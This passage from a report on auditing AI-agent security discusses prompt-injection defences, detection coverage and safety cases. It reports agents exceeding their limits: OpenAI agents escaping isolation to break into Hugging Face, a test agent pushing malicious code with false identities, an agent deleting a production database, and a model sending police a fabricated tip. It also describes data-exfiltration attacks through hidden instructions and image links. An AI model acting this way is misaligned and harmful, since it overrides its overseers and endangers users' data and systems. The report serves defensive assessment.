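How strong a prompt-injection defence appears in testing depends heavily on who attacks it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. An auditor who tests a filter only with older attacks could easily approve one that a determined attacker would quickly defeat.

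A low success rate per attempt may still be too high if attackers can keep trying. Suppose each hidden instruction has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the conference agent's defences. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 200 instructions has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once.

Human approval is also hard to judge, because an approval rate does not measure how many dangerous actions people catch. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high rate does not show that users are careless. At that rate, users would refuse 70 of every 1,000 requests. If 20 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the 70 refusals might include all of them or none. Measuring how many dangerous actions users catch requires knowing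 which requests were dangerous.

Checking whether a control is present takes little effort and catches the worst cases, where the control was never installed. Even multi-factor authentication, the weakest control in Marsh's data, was associated with fewer claims. The check also shows which controls to go on and test, and may save the effort of testing those that are missing.

### What coverage figures leave out

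Security teams often measure the strength of their defences by the share of known attack techniques they can detect. They usually take the techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems, then chart them and colour green the ones they have a detection rule for. Companies could do the same with the techniques in ATLAS or the ten risks on OWASP's agentic list.

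Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, explains why a green square can mislead. An attacker who wants a program to run later on a Windows computer can create a scheduled task with a PowerShell script, a command-line program or a direct change to the Windows Registry. Feffer calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the implementation coverage is 2/8, but the square is still green.

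Suppose a team's chart lists ten techniques, each with eight implementations, and the team's rules detect two implementations of each technique. The team could truthfully report that it covers all ten techniques, but it would detect only 20 of the 80 implementations.

The rules also differ in quality, which Feffer divides into robustness and precision. A robust rule is hard for an attacker to evade, and a precise rule rarely flags normal activity as an attack. A rule that matches one malicious file name is precise but not robust, because the attacker can rename the file. A rule that flags every scheduled task is harder to evade, but it also flags routine maintenance, and staff may learn to ignore its alerts.

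*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 rules that use Windows security logs. It found that mapping rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show how deep or how good the coverage is.

The research programme Sundar directs at the same centre then studied the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. High coverage of techniques could again hide implementations the rules missed and weaknesses in the rules' robustness and precision. Volt Typhoon is a demanding test of precision because it is known for using tools already installed on its victims' computers, which administrators also use every day.

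Commercial data suggest that some detection rules marked as deployed do not work at all. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that the security company Conifers assessed 14,652 such rules among its customers. In the average organisation, 47 per cent needed attention, although coverage dashboards showed them as deployed. Some would never fire because they contained logic errors or searched a table that lacked the necessary data.

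The 47 per cent includes rules that duplicate others or produce too many alerts, so it is not a failure rate. Conifers also studied only its own customers, who may have hired it because they were having trouble with detection.

Agents have the same problem with coverage. The conference company could mark prompt injection as covered because it has a filter that checks web pages for hidden text. An attacker could instead put the instruction in an image, a PDF brochure or a reply to one of the agent's emails. The chart would still show prompt injection in green, even though the filter covers only one route.

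Partial coverage still helps when an attack takes several steps. Suppose an attacker needs three techniques and picks one of eight implementations of each at random. Rules that detect two of the eight for each technique would catch at least one step 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^3). But an attacker who knew which implementations the rules detect would avoid them, and the figure would fall to zero. A chart more reliably shows where a team has no rules at all.

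### Permissions that are dangerous together

A reviewer who considers each of the conference agent's permissions separately will find a good reason for all of them.

| Permission | Why a reviewer might approve it | What it contributes to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Read client notes | The agent needs them to choose a suitable venue | Private data worth stealing |
| Open venues' websites | The pages are public | Untrusted content, which may contain instructions |
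| Send email | Clients expect to receive the comparison | An outbound channel for the data |

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". None of the permissions is faulty, and the agent uses each for the kind of action it was meant to allow. But together they let an attacker use hidden text on a venue's page to leak the client notes. Removing any one of the three would stop this particular attack.

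The approved list of recipients excludes the attacker's address, but the agent can still send data out through the web tool. The hidden instruction could be to open a page on the venue's website with the client's name and budget added to the end of the web address. The venue's server normally logs every address that a visitor requests, so the attacker could read the data there. A reviewer who had classified web access as "read only" would have missed this.

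Dividing the work between two agents may not help. Suppose one agent reads websites and writes summaries, while another reads the summaries and the client notes and sends the emails. The first agent has no private data, and the second never opens a website. But the first may copy the hidden instruction into its summary, and the second may obey it. The company could complete a checklist for each agent, approve both, and still have the original problem.

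Checking every combination of capabilities quickly becomes laborious. ARC's 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, most of them harmless. GovTech leaves combinations to the assessment of residual risk.

A catalogue can include a known combination as its own entry. That would work for the trifecta, which is simple to describe and which a reviewer can look for in any system. It would help less with a combination nobody has noticed yet, particularly if the parts belong to different suppliers and no single reviewer sees them all.

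### Changes after the review

An agent can change after a review. A developer may add a tool, or the supplier may replace the model, which can change how readily the agent obeys a hidden instruction. The company may also change its agent unintentionally by updating a tool.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on an unofficial package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as described, but the next contained an extra line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. If a company had carefully reviewed the fifteenth version and then let updates install automatically, its checklist would have been accurate even while the package leaked every email its agents sent through it.

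A control can also stop working even if nobody changes it. Rutger de Boer, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, attributes stale detection rules mainly to changes in the data they search. If the conference company's mail provider renamed a field in its logs, for instance, a rule that searched the old field would find nothing and raise no alarm, and the dashboard would look the same as in a month without incidents.

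Agents change often enough that even a small risk per change can add up between reviews. A Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, for example, is valid for one year. Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes two changes a month to its agent, and each has a 2 per cent chance of disabling a control that the review relied on. The chance that at least one change has done so by the end of the year is 1 − 0.98^24, or 38 per cent.

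Some changes make an agent safer, and a later model may resist attacks that worked on an earlier one. Older controls can also remain effective. Woods and Seymour note that patching and reducing the attack surface, both decades old, still rank among the most effective measures. An approved list in the mail system will probably remain useful through several model changes because it does not depend on how the model behaves. Results from a prompt-injection test become outdated much sooner, and a new model is a good reason to discard them.

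### Which controls a checklist can verify

Checklists work best for controls that are settings in ordinary software, which a reviewer can look up and test. They work badly when the answer is a rate, such as how often a filter misses an attack, or depends on a person's attention.

| Control | What a checklist can verify | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Which files, tools and recipients the agent's account can reach | Whether the permitted actions are harmful in combination |
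| Logging | Whether each tool writes to a log that the agent cannot edit | Whether anyone would notice an attack in the log |
| Isolation settings | Whether network rules block the agent from the internet and other systems | Whether the agent could exploit an unknown flaw to get out |
| Guardrail accuracy | Whether a filter is installed and switched on | How many attacks it misses, especially when attackers adapt |
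| Quality of human review | Whether a person must approve an action, and who approved it | Whether that person understood the request and would refuse a bad one |
| Agent behaviour | Which model, instructions and version the company deployed | How the agent acts in situations that nobody has tested |

The first three controls also have limits. A correct setting does not guarantee isolation against a very capable agent, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first got past their isolation controls. But a reviewer can determine what the setting is, and the remaining doubt is fairly narrow. For the last three controls, a tick shows only that there is something to test.

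Organisations may also pay too much attention to controls that are easy to check. Woods and Seymour found that researchers had mostly studied controls visible from outside a network, because these are the easiest to measure. They warn against reading much into the lack of evidence for other controls. The same caution applies to an agent's checklist, where a dozen ticks for access settings can make one vague entry on human review look like a minor omission.

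A client of the conference company could reasonably rely on a recent, well-tested checklist as evidence that the agent's account cannot open the payroll folder. The client would need different evidence that the agent quotes venues' prices correctly, such as a count of the errors in the last 500 prices it quoted.

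## What can be added to a catalogue

A checklist for the conference agent would probably cover its mail tool, but it might leave out calendar invitations and web addresses, which can also carry a client's notes to an outsider. To find such gaps, the company can attack a copy of the agent, or write out the full argument for the agent's safety and look for weaknesses in it. It can also revise the checklist after every incident and every change to the agent.

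### Testing the whole system

Testers start with a working copy of the agent, an inventory of what it can reach, and the outcomes the company most wants to avoid. They attack the copy, record each step, and add what they learn to the risk register.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA tested its own research assistant, AI-Q. A user uploads documents and asks a question. The assistant searches the documents and the web, summarises the results, refines the summary with further searches and formats a report. It always follows this order, and no model chooses which tool to use next, so it has less freedom than the conference agent.

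If testers hide an instruction in one of the documents such a system searches and the report shows no effect, they cannot tell whether the model resisted the instruction or the search never returned the document. Ghosh and colleagues therefore inserted hostile text directly into the search results and measured its effect after each of three stages. This method is faster and its results are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how often a hostile page would reach the assistant in real use.

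The testers wrote 22 scenarios. In some, hidden text was meant to make the assistant add a phishing link or report false financial figures. In others, the user asked for something harmful, such as information on producing methamphetamine. Each scenario had 21 versions of the attack, and the testers ran each version five times because a model's responses vary. That makes 2,310 runs and, with three stages per run, 6,930 measurements. The published data set has 10,796 runs because it also includes runs with defences, a second set of tests on harmful content, some additional attacks and 400 harmless requests.

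The scores run from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a complete success. For hostile text in the search results, the average fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, perhaps because the later stages dropped material unrelated to the question. For harmful requests from the user, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. (The paper also says that the two later stages reduced the risk from hostile text by 68 and 65 per cent. These are probably the shares that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.)

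NVIDIA could not have learned from a general entry on prompt injection which stages of its assistant weaken an attack. But the average scores make the assistant look safer than it is, because at least one attack succeeded completely in 19 of the 22 scenarios. Another language model did much of the scoring. It agreed exactly with human reviewers on 77 per cent of a sample of 99 reports and gave slightly lower scores than they did on average, so the published figures may understate the risk a little.

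One of the successful attacks would also threaten the conference agent. The attacker used hidden text to instruct the assistant to put an image in its report and include the user's email address and identification number in the links. The assistant did so, under the heading "Essential Instructions for Report Rendering". If a user opened the report in a program that loads images automatically, the program would send the email address to the attacker's server without a click from the user.

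The team then added an instruction to the final stage telling the assistant not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. It reran a few scenarios in which the assistant had consistently been vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in every scenario. The team did not measure whether the assistant became less useful, for example by omitting legitimate references. It concluded that defences in the prompt are insufficient on their own, which is consistent with David C's advice to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

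NVIDIA was both the assistant's developer and its main evaluator. Eight of the paper's eleven authors work there, and the other three work for Lakera AI, whose proprietary attack tool produced variants of the attacks. Both companies therefore had some interest in the results. The findings are unflattering to the assistant, and other researchers can inspect the published runs, but they cannot see which scenarios the team considered and left out.

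The paper claims to have found new risks, but the team chose each attack's objective in advance, so the study is better evidence of how known risks arise in a particular system. It did not cover misuse of powerful tools, manipulation over a long conversation, or accidents with no attacker.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), by three IBM employees, has a similar limit. It proposes turning an agent's risk register into a bank of test scenarios and calculating a score for how well the agent's safeguards cover the identified risks. The score would help a company compare one version of its agent with the next, but an agent could score very well and still have a risk that nobody had registered.

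Testers need some time without a script to look for risks the catalogue doesn't list. The conference company could give a tester a copy of the agent and a single goal, such as getting a client's budget to an outside server, and let the tester decide how to achieve it. The result will depend heavily on the tester's skill.

### A safety case for the conference agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The author also lists any doubt that would defeat each claim, so that a reviewer knows what to challenge.

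Suppose the conference company claims that, when its agent compares venues, a client's notes will reach no one outside the company except that client. The company argues that the agent can open only one client's notes at a time, and that every route out of the company is either closed or leads to that client.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only the notes of the client it is working for | A list of everything its account can reach, and a failed attempt to open another client's file | The account has wider access that it inherited from an employee |
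| The mail system delivers the agent's messages only to that client | The mail rule, and a comparison of all logged recipients with the jobs | The approved list includes other clients |
| The agent cannot use the web once it has opened the notes | A test in which the web tool refuses every request | The agent's memory carries the notes into its next job |
| The email itself cannot pass data to a third party | None yet | The email contains an image from an outside server |

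The catalogue is most useful for the claims in the first two rows. ARC's register has a control on minimum permissions, and the records an auditor would check for that control can serve as evidence here. The claims in the other two rows are less likely to come from a catalogue, because they depend on how this agent's tools work together.

The doubt in the last row comes from NVIDIA's test. Hidden text on a venue's page could make the agent email the client an image whose web address contains the client's budget. The client would be an approved recipient, but loading the image would send the budget to the attacker. The company could stop images from loading by having the mail system send the agent's messages as plain text. A client might still click a link with the budget in its address, so the company would have to restrict links too.

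The whole safety case fails if one of its four claims is not satisfied, because an attacker needs only one route. A checklist would make three satisfied claims look like 75 per cent completion.

The argument also assumes that the table includes every route, which no single piece of evidence can prove. The company can support this assumption with an inventory of the agent's tools and some unscripted testing, and a reviewer should spend most of their time on this assumption. The claim is deliberately narrow, so an agent could fully satisfy it and still quote every client the wrong price.

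### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and severely criticised all three organisations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Those involved generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for some thirty years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

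The Nimrod's safety case failed despite having an independent adviser, so adding a reviewer's signature to the conference company's safety case would give little protection. A developer in a hurry to launch could write the table at the last minute and choose four doubts that are easy to dismiss. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people who work with the system. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of documenting safety.

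For the conference agent, this might mean a single page written by the developer and the mail administrator, plus a colleague whose job is to defeat it. The colleague needs the authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the "none yet" in the last row could easily stay for a year.

### Incidents and near misses

Companies also learn about risks missing from a catalogue when something goes wrong. On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such events. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

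The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on its task or the means of human oversight. It need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes, shows where the line falls. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. This was probably still a control incident, because the agent had already left its task. If staff had noticed before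 the run that the agent could contact real maintainers, that would have been a near miss. (The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary products.)

The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, since an attacker directed it, so they do not count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. This is reasonable for laboratories that want to know what their agents do without instruction. But this rule would exclude the conference company's most likely leak, so the company should also record attacks, successful or not.

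NIST may publish a better-fitting guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

The recommended practices for evidence include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct what the agent did, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps check them should come from a different family from the model under investigation. The organisation should also preserve records of actions that the system rejected and, as far as the investigation requires, the model and its environment.

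Rejected actions are particularly useful for finding near misses. If the mail system refuses 40 messages to the same unlisted address in one night, no client has lost anything, but something has probably told the agent to send them. A company that logs only delivered mail would have no record of these attempts.

Before restarting an agent, the organisation should rebuild it from verified copies, confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. National Law Review gives the example of replaying the incident. Running the agent again may not be enough, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem was raised at a NIST workshop. The organisation can instead feed the recorded actions to the strengthened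 controls and see whether they block them, but this tests only one sequence of actions, and an attacker may use a different one.

The organisation should then record the residual risk it has accepted and write a report on the incident. It should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies set the same condition for starting training runs, evaluations and deployments. "Satisfied" is a loose standard, and a revised safety case would at least give leaders a specific argument to accept or reject.

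All of this depends on noticing the incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites long delays. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. The author recommends checking the logs of the systems an agent acts on, because the agent does not write them. His company has an interest in such advice, but the advice is sound, and the conference company can follow it using the logs its mail provider already keeps.

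### When to revise the register

An incident report improves a register only if somebody has to act on the report. The organisation can make this more likely by recording, for each entry, the evidence behind its score, along with the model version, tools and permissions in use at the last review. Four kinds of event should then reopen the affected entries.

| Event | Entries to reopen | What to do with the old evidence |
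|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss, in the company or elsewhere | Those on the path the incident took, and any with a low score because it had never happened | Rescore the likelihood, and add an entry if none fits |
| A changed model | Those that depend on how the model behaves | Repeat the prompt-injection tests, but keep evidence about mail and account settings |
| A new tool or permission | Those for the new capability, and for its combinations with existing ones | Check every claim about routes in the safety case |
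| A failed test | Every entry that relies on the failed control | Stop counting the control until it passes again |

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a case that fits two of these rows. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. A review when PocketOS granted that permission might have caught the danger. The news should have prompted other companies to check their own agents for the same permission.

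Reopening an entry must have a consequence, or the entry will sit in a queue. The conference company could keep a new tool switched off until somebody has reviewed its entries and, after a failed test, let the agent draft emails but not send them. This gives the developer a reason to finish the review quickly, but also to do it carelessly.

The number of reviews can easily become unmanageable. Suppose the company makes 24 changes a year and has 38 applicable risks. Reviewing the whole register for each change would mean 912 entry reviews a year. If each change affects four entries on average, and the register shows which ones, the company needs only 96.

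A supplier can update a hosted model without the company's knowledge. The company can ask for a fixed version or, if the supplier does not offer one, repeat a few standard tests every week.

The company should also tell the catalogue's publisher when it finds a risk that no entry covers. Eurasia Review proposes that near-miss reports record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it and what the effects were. Short answers on these five points would be enough for the publisher to decide whether other users need a new entry, and the company can leave out the client's name.

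### Cost and skill

The costs below are rough judgements for a company with one or two agents.

| Addition | Main cost | Skill required | What a small organisation could adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole system | Building a safe copy, running attacks and checking results | Engineering, and experience of attacking language models | A small test of the worst outcome |
| Safety case | A few days of staff time, and more after major changes | Detailed knowledge of the agent, and a critical reader | One page on the worst outcome |
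| Incident log and update triggers | A little time for each event, indefinitely | Ordinary administration, and someone who can read logs | All of it |

A small organisation should probably begin with the incident log and the triggers, because they need no specialist and will show where the other two are worth the effort. The one-page safety case comes next. Writing it requires more thought than money, and the organisation may find a flaw in the argument before it has tested anything.

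Most small companies could not run NVIDIA's programme. Ghosh and colleagues say that placing the measuring points and designing the scenarios currently takes expertise and engineering effort. But the conference company could copy a few venue pages, hide ten different instructions in them and run its agent five times on each one. The agent would use invented client notes and a mail account that doesn't deliver messages.

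If none of the 50 runs leaked anything, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 3/50, or 6 per cent per attempt, for instructions like those ten. That bound is optimistic, because the five runs of each instruction are not independent. A single leak, however, would prove the claim in the safety case false.
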